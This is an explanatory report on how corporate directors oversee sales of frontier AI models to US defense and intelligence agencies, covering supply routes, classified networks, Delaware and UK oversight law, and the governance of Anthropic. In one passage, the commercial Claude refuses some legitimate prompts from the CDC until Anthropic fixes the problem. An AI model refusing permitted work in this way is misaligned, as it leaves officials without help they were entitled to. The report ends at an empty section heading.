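# Corporate board oversight of frontier AI models sold to defense and intelligence agencies

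## How frontier models reach defense and intelligence customers

Board oversight of frontier AI in defense is how a company's directors supervise the sale of its most capable AI models to military and intelligence agencies. In the United States, these sales grew within about two years from a few partnerships to agreements with most of the country's leading AI companies. Much of the work runs on classified networks, which are government computer systems cut off from the public internet and restricted to people with security clearances. The customer that appears most often in the public record is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

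A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable AI models of its time. Those relevant to this report are mostly large language models, which developers train on enormous collections of text to answer questions, write documents and code, and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to four leading US frontier companies: Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT), and xAI (Grok). SpaceX has since absorbed xAI (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026), so questions about Grok now go to SpaceX's directors.

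A company's board of directors, usually elected by shareholders, appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and approves the largest decisions. Directors may meet only a handful of times a year, and many have other jobs, so they depend heavily on what management chooses to tell them. The chief executive and staff run the company. They train the models, write the usage policy (the list of things customers may not do with the models) and negotiate with the government. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally traded emails and draft contract language with a Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In a negotiation like that one, the board's job is to decide beforehand which terms need its approval and to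 make sure that bad news will reach it.

### Unclassified, controlled and classified networks

How much a company can learn about the use of its model depends a good deal on where the model runs. The Pentagon rates cloud computing environments by Impact Level, which rises with the sensitivity of the data. Levels 4 and 5 include controlled unclassified information, which the government keeps from the public but does not classify, such as some personnel records. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes Level 5 as the highest level for such information. Level 6 holds information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is higher still. Secret is the middle of the three usual US classification levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists as confidential,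 secret and top secret.

Officials often refer to the Pentagon's networks by name. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, told a conference in September 2026 that frontier models would spread from the Pentagon's controlled unclassified network to SIPR, which carries secret material, then to JWICS, which carries top secret material, and then to special access programs, which restrict information further. Harper (2026) reported the remarks in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Each move to a more restricted network matters to boards because fewer people at the company may lawfully know what the customer is doing.

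### Three supply routes

A developer can sign an agreement directly with the Pentagon, as OpenAI did for classified work on February 27, 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model runs only in the cloud, never on devices in the field. OpenAI keeps control of the model's technical safeguards, such as training it to refuse some requests and running classifiers that score what users ask. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government's users. An update a few days later said that the deal did not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), and that serving them would require a new agreement. A director who hears only that the company "has a Pentagon contract" therefore does not know which agencies are customers.

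Other developers have made similar deals. xAI agreed to run Grok on the classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, and Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April 2026. Google confirmed that the contract exists but did not discuss the details (Urwin, 2026, *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*).

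An agency can also get a model through a cloud provider it already uses. The developer makes the model available to the provider, the provider obtains government authorization to offer it at a given classification level, and the agency uses it through its existing account. OpenAI's models were available this way well before OpenAI had its own classified agreement. Microsoft (2025) reported that the Pentagon authorized its Azure OpenAI Service for Level 6 in February 2025, and that the service gained authorization for Microsoft's top secret cloud at about the same time.

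OpenAI wrote a year later that it had at first held back from a classified contract because it did not feel its safeguards were ready. That is compatible with the authorization, since the service was Microsoft's and an authorization does not prove that anyone used it. But the two facts suggest that a board that reviews only its own company's contracts with the government could miss a classified deployment.

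In March 2026 OpenAI added a second cloud seller, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for classified and unclassified government work. Sriram (2026) reported in *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* that OpenAI could do this because it had revised its agreement with Microsoft to allow sales to national security customers through rival clouds. Sriram describes the Amazon deal as a way to serve the Pentagon under the February agreement, so one sale can use both the direct and cloud routes.

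The remaining route goes through a prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the government and may build another firm's model into its own product. Anthropic entered classified work this way. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir, a data analytics company with a large government business, announced that Claude was available inside Palantir's AI platform. Anthropic supplied the model, an Amazon service ran it, and Palantir hosted the system in an environment with Level 6 accreditation. Intelligence and defense agencies reached Claude by logging in to Palantir's software. Developers have an ordinary commercial reason to accept so many intermediaries. According to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), firms that have already mastered the government's contracting requirements have a head start.

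Here the agency contracts with Palantir. Anthropic's usage policy applied to the Pentagon's work because the partners who ran the platforms had agreed to it. The supply chain can be longer. The District Court found that defense contractors sell the government products that contain Claude, or that they made with Claude's help, "to various degrees". Nothing in the court's account suggests that Anthropic has a full list of them.

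Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before they approve it for operational use, however it reaches the customer. Anthropic does not perform or supervise those tests. It supplies the finished model and answers the testers' questions.

### Commercial models and government versions

National security agencies may use different models from the public. Anthropic trains a separate family, Claude Gov, for customers in classified environments. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models refuse less often when given classified material, understand intelligence and defense documents better, and are stronger in languages and dialects important to national security. The company says they went through the same safety testing as its other models.

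In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Refusals that make sense for an anonymous member of the public can hinder an official who works on dangerous subjects, and a government version partly addresses this problem.

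The protections on the commercial Claude and Claude Gov also differ. The District Court describes three layers on the commercial Claude: training that steers the model's behavior, safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards are reduced to a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy for Pentagon work was also looser. As of January 2026, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

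OpenAI has used this contrast as a selling point. In a February 2026 statement, published the day after it won the business, OpenAI said that other labs had "reduced or removed" their guardrails for national security customers and relied on usage policies instead, whereas it supplies no model without safety training. This is a competitor's description, and the court's findings support only part of it. They confirm that monitoring is more limited, but they don't support the suggestion that no technical safeguards remained, because Claude Gov has some of the commercial protections.

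### The 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps rather than just answering a question. OpenAI had received its award the month before. The four awards would total $800 million only if the Pentagon exercised every option in each, which Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out was not guaranteed.

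CDAO's announcement did not name the legal form of the awards, but Anthropic called its own a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". The Pentagon's notice of the OpenAI award, which the contract database HigherGov reproduces under *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, used the same term. An other transaction agreement is a contract that falls outside most of the federal government's standard purchasing rules, so the two sides can negotiate its terms more freely. A prototype agreement pays for a trial version that may lead to a production contract. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), which draws on a survey of and interviews with decision-makers at AI companies, concluded that they found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its traditional contracting rules and preferred flexible,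 negotiated agreements to fixed requirements. For directors, one consequence is that many of the terms, including limits on use, are negotiable, and someone at the company has to decide what to ask for.

The ceilings are a poor guide to actual spending. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI's agreement at the time of award, and HigherGov's record, last modified in March 2026, still showed a total of about $2 million, with the end date moved to June 2027. A board that reviewed only contracts above some revenue threshold might never have seen this one. The contracts that grow out of such agreements are also hard to track. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed prototype agreements for weapon systems and recommended that the Pentagon set up a systematic way to track the resulting production contracts, and the Pentagon agreed.

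### GenAI.mil and the classified agreements of 2026

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal website that offers commercial AI models to about three million service members, civilians and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the site. Anthropic's Claude was supposed to follow, but a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over limits on how the model could be used ended that plan. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026. They are authorized up to Impact Level 5, which allows unclassified work, including some that is sensitive.

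Adoption was fast by every count, but officials gave conflicting numbers. The Pentagon reported 1.3 million users after five months. Mazol said on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used the platform, roughly half a million of them almost every day, and that about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI before it was introduced. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to another senior official. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the total number who have ever used the platform, so either one figure was out of date or the officials were counting different things.

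Classified use expanded at the same time. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists both model developers and companies better known for chips or cloud computing, but does not include Anthropic.

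### Known uses, and what directors cannot see

Public accounts of how agencies use the models are general. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Palantir and Anthropic described using the models to sift large volumes of data and help officials make time-sensitive decisions. Unclassified uses are more routine and much better documented. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms.

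Far less is public about how the models are used on classified networks. The May announcement promised better "situational understanding" and support for decisions in complex operations, which could describe almost anything from summarizing reports to choosing targets. Federal News Network noted that it was unclear how the Pentagon would use the tools, and Senator Warren's office raised the concern that the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public.

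The companies may not know much more about how these customers use their models. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or directly see how the Pentagon uses it, and the court described its usage policy for that work as a purely contractual limit that the company has no technical means to enforce. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it independently verify that the Pentagon respects its limits. Even if that is right, the people who do this hold security clearances and may not be free to tell a director without one what they have found. Directors remain responsible for overseeing the company, including a product whose most consequential uses they may be barred from seeing.

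## What the law requires directors to oversee

Corporate law requires directors to try in good faith to learn whether the company is breaking the law, and to act when they find that it is. It does not require them to prevent every misuse of the company's product, or even to know about most of it, though the stakes of military AI might suggest a stricter duty. The rules come from the state where the company is incorporated. Delaware's cases matter most here because Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are Delaware corporations. Those cases do not bind SpaceX, which moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, or Microsoft, which is incorporated in Washington State.

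Most decisions about military work fall under the business judgment rule. Judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless a plaintiff rebuts that presumption, the judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. The rule protects a board whether it approves a Pentagon contract or turns one down.

Two duties underlie the presumption. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate, and they breach it through gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company. Delaware courts treat the duty of oversight as part of loyalty, which makes the oversight duty much harder to breach.

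### How the duty developed

The duty is usually named after Caremark, a health-care company whose employees allegedly broke federal and state health-care laws. The government investigated the company for four years. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996) reviewed a proposed settlement of a suit against its directors. He was then chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about corporate duties. Allen wrote that directors must satisfy themselves that the company's reporting system will bring them the right information in time. They can decide how detailed the system should be, and are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. He found that Caremark's directors appeared to have followed procedures to keep themselves informed, and called the plaintiffs' theory possibly the most difficult in corporate law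 on which to win.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid about $50 million in fines and penalties over violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions. Shareholders sued fifteen current and former directors and lost, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2006). The board had put considerable resources into compliance, and the system's failure did not make the directors disloyal.

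*Stone* established the two grounds for director liability that courts still use. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, and so miss the warnings it produces. In either case, a plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty (*Stone*, quoted in Compliance Week). Shapira (2025), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, calls these information-systems claims and red-flags claims, respectively.

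Courts routinely dismissed these suits until *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The shareholder who sued had first obtained company records, which showed that no board committee dealt with food safety, no procedure required managers to report on it, and the board had no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received reports that amounted to red, or at least yellow, flags. The directors heard some favorable news about food safety, but nothing in the minutes indicated that they ever heard about those reports.

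Blue Bell's directors argued that regulators inspected the plants, employees had safety manuals, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court rejected this defense because managers at any company discuss operations with the board, and the duty would mean nothing if that were enough. Nominal compliance with food regulations showed only what the managers were doing. Food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker, so the board itself had to try to monitor it. The ruling let the suit proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, but did not find the directors liable.

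Blue Bell made ice cream under detailed food-safety law, but a frontier AI developer has no comparable body of law to follow on how the military may use its model. The rules the developer itself must obey in defense work are mostly procurement law, export controls and the requirements for handling classified information. A court looking for the company's central compliance risks would probably start with those rules, though this is uncertain. *Operational AI Washing*, written by lawyers at the firm Akerman and published in Law360, points out that Delaware's courts have not reached a final decision applying the oversight duty to failures of AI governance.

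Boeing's shareholders relied on the reasoning in *Marchand* when they sued the company's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Their complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, did not regularly discuss it, and responded inadequately to the first crash. The Court of Chancery let the suit proceed in 2021, and the parties then settled for $237.5 million and a set of safety reforms. *Duty of Oversight* (Ervine, 2026) describes the settlement as one of the largest ever in a suit of this type. The money went to Boeing because shareholders bring such suits on the company's behalf.

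In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior executives who run a company, in a case where McDonald's shareholders had accused its former head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. However, the court dismissed the claims against the company's directors because they had responded to the problem. An officer's duty covers his or her own area and includes passing serious warnings upward. At an AI developer, the executive in charge of government business would have this duty for that area.

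### Bad faith and the obstacles to a suit

Bad faith here means intentionally neglecting a duty or consciously disregarding it. Gross negligence, which Delaware judges treat as close to recklessness, is not enough. This difference decides most cases because Delaware lets companies put an exculpation clause in their charters, and most large companies have one. The clause frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. At those companies, a shareholder who proves only that the board was careless will recover nothing from its members. Since 2022, companies have been able to protect officers similarly, but not against suits on the company's behalf, which is the usual form of an oversight claim.

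Directors rarely write down that they have decided to ignore a legal problem, so judges infer their state of mind from what they did. According to Shapira, judges in an information-systems claim ask how central the neglected risk was to the business, and in a red-flags claim they ask how clear the warnings were and how closely they matched what later went wrong.

Law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI changes none of this but does create a new kind of warning. If directors learn that an automated monitor is missing violations and keep relying on it, a court may infer conscious disregard. Matera is writing about companies that use AI to police themselves, but the point applies at least as well to a developer that depends on classifiers to catch misuse of its own model.

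A plaintiff must also show demand futility, meaning that it would be futile to ask the board to sue. The claim belongs to the company, which paid the fines, so a shareholder normally has to ask the board to bring it. Boards seldom choose to sue their own members. The court will excuse the request if at least half the directors could not consider it impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability or are too close to someone who does. The plaintiff has to plead specific facts about each director. In the Blue Bell case, the trial court counted seven of the fifteen directors as unable to be impartial, one fewer than the plaintiff needed for the claims against management. The Supreme Court added an eighth, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the family that ran the company.

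All this happens before discovery, so plaintiffs need good evidence of what the directors knew before they can use the courts' main tool for obtaining it. *Boeing Wins Discovery Stay In Chancery Derivative Suit* (Montgomery, 2025) reported that a judge had refused to let Boeing's shareholders keep demanding records while the company's motion to dismiss was pending.

### The second Boeing suit

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair rivets and never put the bolts back. Nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work. Shareholders sued again, and Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) presented the case as a chance for the court to expand liability for directors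 whose company fails again after promising reform.

The court dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on August 13, 2026. Zurn (2026) described a board very different from Blue Bell's. Boeing's directors had discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and the safety committee that Boeing created under the earlier settlement had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The plaintiffs filled 95 pages of their complaint with the reports these directors received, and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn saw this as an attempt to turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

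The alleged red flags did not support the plaintiffs' claim. Reports of an inexperienced workforce and of defects that needed repair described business problems, not violations of law. The directors knew that aviation regulators had sent Boeing letters of investigation, but the plaintiffs did not show that the directors knew what the letters were about. Other reports described real problems, including debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts, and retaliation against employees, but the plaintiffs did not connect them to the missing bolts. A red flag must resemble the later harm closely enough that ignoring it helped cause that harm.

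The ruling is hardest to accept on "stamping", in which workers certify a manufacturing step as properly done when it is not. The directors learned in 2023 that violations had held steady since 2021 despite efforts to reduce them. Zurn still classed this as a continuing risk that management was addressing with new training and studies of the causes, and saw no need for the board to intervene. So a persistent violation may not be a red flag if it is reported with a serious plan to fix it, even if the plan is not working. That seems lenient toward a board whose company had already promised regulators and shareholders to do better. But if every failed fix exposed directors to liability, managers would have a strong reason to report less.

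Most corporate lawyers found the decision reassuring. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises many boards, called it a "welcome reminder" that a documented good-faith effort protects directors. A commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, went further in its title. "Narrow" may be too strong, since Zurn applied existing tests to a board that had plainly tried. But the decision did not support the idea that repeat offenders face a stricter standard.

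The treatment of the regulators' letters is especially relevant to a developer with classified customers, because secrecy can leave its directors knowing that something is wrong but not what. Directors in that position may not have received a red flag at all. But a board that makes no attempt to learn about a central legal risk exposes itself to the other ground of liability, the one at issue in Blue Bell.

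### Legal risk, business risk and illegal profit

The Boeing decision relied heavily on a distinction between legal and business risk that comes from older cases. Citigroup's shareholders sued after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. The Court of Chancery dismissed their suit in 2009, reasoning that a judge looking back at a loss can hardly tell whether the directors weighed the risk badly or were unlucky.

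The SolarWinds case is closer to an AI supplier's situation. Hackers had planted malicious code in the company's software, which many government agencies used, and shareholders blamed the board for neglecting security. The court dismissed the case in 2022. It held that where no statute or regulation sets the level of protection, directors decide how much effort to spend on stopping other people's crimes. The judge could imagine an extreme case in which directors handled a business risk in such bad faith that they became liable, but noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability on that basis alone.

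Directors do not have this freedom when a business plan depends on breaking the law. Massey Energy ran a coal mine where an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Shareholders alleged that its chief executive dominated the board, knowingly violated mine-safety law and put miners at risk to cut costs. The Court of Chancery wrote in 2011 that directors are disloyal to their company if they knowingly make it break the law for profit. This applies even if the fines would cost less than compliance.

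Shapira treats this as a separate type, the business-plan claim, and limits it to deliberate decisions to violate a clear rule. Companies often act on a reading of the law that a regulator may later reject, and that is ordinary risk-taking. Boeing's shareholders tried this theory too, challenging production targets that the board had approved. They failed partly because they never alleged that the targets were illegal, and partly because Boeing had delayed the targets when problems arose. Much of the law on military AI is unsettled, so a board that approves a sale on careful legal advice is safe from such a claim even if a court later rejects that advice.

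### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary corporation who turn down a profitable contract should be able to connect the refusal to the company's long-term value, which is usually not hard because staff and customers may leave over a controversial contract. Directors of a public benefit corporation may give up profit for the sake of the public benefit itself.

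The statute does not specify which interests directors should favor. One board could reasonably decide that the public benefits when a democracy's armed forces have the best models, and another that some uses are too dangerous to supply at any price. Courts will respect either decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Since 2020, when directors without a conflict fail to balance those interests, the failure has not counted as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. An exculpation clause will therefore normally protect those directors from paying damages.

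Only shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the company's shares, alone or together, can sue over the balance. In a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2 percent is $10 billion of stock. Members of the public cannot sue, even if the company's stated purpose is to benefit them. The threshold applies only to suits over balancing. A shareholder with a few shares can still bring an ordinary oversight claim if he or she owned them at the time of the alleged wrong.

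Directors of a public benefit corporation must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted its purpose and the interests of those it affects. The statute does not require them to publish the report.

### Shareholders' access to records

The shareholders in *Marchand* and the second Boeing case got their evidence through section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) noted that plaintiffs still build oversight claims this way.

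In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Courts had sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails and text messages, but the statute now limits most requests to a list of formal documents, including board and committee minutes, materials directors received in connection with actions they took, and recent annual financial statements. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. To get anything beyond the list, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. If a company has kept no minutes, the court can order it to produce the functional equivalent.

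The change makes it harder to find a warning that an engineer gave an executive but that never reached the board. It may also exclude some of the board's own materials. A committee that hears a report on a military deployment and asks questions but doesn't vote has arguably not taken an "action", so a company could argue that the slides fall outside the list. Much of a board's oversight happens in meetings like that. The minutes are still available, however, and what they omit can hurt directors, as it did at Blue Bell. Conversely, Ervine says a good written record may persuade plaintiffs' lawyers not to sue.

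### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose a Delaware company supplies a frontier model to the Pentagon. Analysts use it to sort surveillance reports, a commander relies partly on their work to order a strike, and the strike kills thirty civilians. The strike is lawful. The law of war forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but it does not forbid all civilian harm. Newspapers name the company, engineers resign, and commercial customers leave.

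The shareholders have almost no claim. The company broke no law, and the directors accepted the risk of losing staff and customers when they approved the sale. Internal reports that the model makes mistakes would not help the shareholders, because they warn of a general risk, not a violation. The victims' families have suffered far more, but the directors owe them no duties, and they cannot bring the company's claim. If the company is a public benefit corporation, the directors arguably had to consider the civilians because its conduct affects them. Minutes showing that they did so would very probably be enough to defeat a claim on that ground.

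If the strike was instead unlawful, the violation would ordinarily be the government's. To hold the directors liable, the shareholders would need to show that the company itself broke the law, perhaps by knowingly assisting a war crime, and that the directors disregarded this in bad faith. Most military harms, however grave, would not support an oversight claim because a government official usually makes the fatal decision, the harm falls on people outside the company, and no law that binds the supplier forbids the sale.

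A false certification is much more dangerous for directors. Suppose the contract requires the company to test each version of the model for a certain security flaw and certify the result before the agency pays. Engineers skip the test for three versions, and managers certify them anyway. An internal auditor tells the board's audit committee, which discusses the matter but takes no action, and the company keeps sending invoices.

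The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim, and a whistleblower who sues on its behalf can keep a share. The company's best defense may be that the falsehood was not material. The US Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government pays a claim when it actually knows that the supplier has not met a requirement, the payment is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

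If that defense fails, the shareholders have most of what they need: a clear law, a loss to the company, and minutes showing that the directors learned of the violation and let it continue. The warning also matches the harm exactly. If the directors let the invoices continue because stopping them would cost too much, the case begins to resemble Massey.

If the committee had ordered the tests, stopped the invoices and told the Pentagon, the suit against the directors would fail, even though the company might still owe a great deal of money. The decision on Boeing's stamping problem suggests that a serious but unsuccessful attempt to fix the problem might also protect them.

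That defense would be much weaker if false invoices kept going out in the meantime, because directors' discretion over how to repair a violation does not allow them to choose to continue it. If the auditor's report never reached the board, a court would ask whether the directors had tried at all to monitor compliance with government contracts. A board with a working audit committee would probably win, as AmSouth's did, even if the company had to pay triple damages for its own recklessness.

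The last case concerns the company's usage policy. The contract forbids mass domestic surveillance, one of the company's red lines. An employee with a security clearance discovers that an agency is using the model for such surveillance through a prime contractor's platform and tells the general counsel. The general counsel informs the board as far as secrecy rules allow. The directors decide not to object because they fear losing the customer.

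That decision probably does not breach the duty of oversight, though many people would find it shameful. The usage policy is the company's own rule. The agency has broken a promise to the company, and whether to enforce a contractual right is a business judgment. Fear of losing a customer is a commercial motive, not bad faith. SolarWinds supports this conclusion, since shareholders in that case also blamed directors for what outsiders had done with the company's product.

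The breach could become a legal problem for the company in two situations. First, if the surveillance is illegal and the company knowingly helps with it, directors who keep the contract for its revenue are choosing illegal profit. Second, if the company has told investors that it enforces its red lines in every deployment, and the directors know this is untrue, the company may be violating securities law. Securities claims can continue after an oversight suit is dismissed. In December 2024, a federal court in Virginia allowed Boeing shareholders' securities claims to proceed, and they were still pending when Zurn dismissed the oversight claims. A firm public promise about red lines can therefore create a legal risk that the usage policy alone does not.

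### Directors' duties in the United Kingdom

British law sets a higher standard for directors than Delaware law does, but gives shareholders less opportunity to enforce it. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors must promote the success of the company for its shareholders as a whole, and must have regard to employees, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. They must also use reasonable care, skill and diligence. Ordinary negligence breaches that duty, and a British company, unlike a Delaware one, cannot excuse it in advance through a clause in its constitution.

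British judges have applied the standard to oversight. After one trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, the government sought to disqualify several of its directors. The High Court held that directors may delegate work but must keep themselves informed and supervise the people who do it. Disqualification bars a person from running companies for up to 15 years. Delaware's oversight cases carry no close equivalent to this penalty, since they depend on shareholders to sue.

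Shareholders who want to sue on a British company's behalf need the court's permission, and they risk paying the other side's costs if they lose. In 2023 the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental group that owned a few shares in Shell, challenge the company's climate strategy. The judge held that the directors were responsible for weighing the competing considerations. A court would probably also refuse permission to challenge a lawful military contract. Such a challenge is unlikely at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, because the parent group owns the company and no outside shareholder could seek permission.

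## Who holds the power to decide at each company

The law leaves most decisions about military work to the directors, so it matters who can choose and remove them. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation elects all of OpenAI's. At Alphabet and SpaceX, founders hold enough votes to pick the directors. Microsoft is the only one of the five companies where ordinary shareholders elect the board.

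People with power over the board may have no say in a particular contract. Boards usually let executives sign contracts up to limits set in an internal policy, which companies rarely publish. It is therefore very hard to learn who gets asked about a defense contract, though fairly easy to learn who could stop one.

### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. It owns the company's single share of Class T stock. That share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it carries no claim on profits and no vote on other shareholder business. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful and that the trust would give a group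 of experts control of the board over time.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees and one vacant seat in October 2026. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organization, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. The other two are familiar with defense work. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security.

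Accounts differ on what the trust can do beyond choosing directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, reported that the trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

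The two accounts can probably be reconciled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examines the charter that applied before Anthropic sold shares to the public. That charter required the company to notify the trust before certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The writer presumes that the notice lets the trust act through its directors. On this reading, trustees who disliked a Pentagon contract could not cancel it themselves, but they could press their directors to do so and replace those who refused.

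It is unclear whether they would get that notice for a defense deal. On a classified cloud, a copy of Claude runs on computers that Anthropic does not control. That might count as a transfer, but not if a transfer means giving up ownership of the model.

Four of the seven board seats belong to the trust, and by loops' count Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan hold three of them. The fourth has been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the board still had a vacancy in late October. That left the trust with three of the six sitting directors, one short of a majority. The other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

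Under the earlier charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for several months he would have decided any vote that split evenly between the trust's directors and the rest. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the vacant seat. Narasimhan joined only in April 2026, so the directors chosen by the trust were probably not a majority during the previous winter's negotiations with the Pentagon either.

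### The founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after the company raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company set out its new voting rules in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, and kept them in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began.

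Anthropic has five classes of stock. Investors can buy Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N has the same economic rights but almost no votes, and belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. Their limited vote matters because both companies also have agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Class T belongs to the trust and Class E to employees.

The seven co-founders hold the only share of the remaining class, F, through a jointly owned company. That share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Issuing new stock cannot dilute that percentage. Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which works out to roughly 1.4 percent of the company. Together, the founders hold a majority of the general vote with about a tenth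 of the economic interest.

The founders must use this power as a group. If most of them cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL. Outsiders would then need more than one election to replace most of the shareholder-elected directors.

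### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

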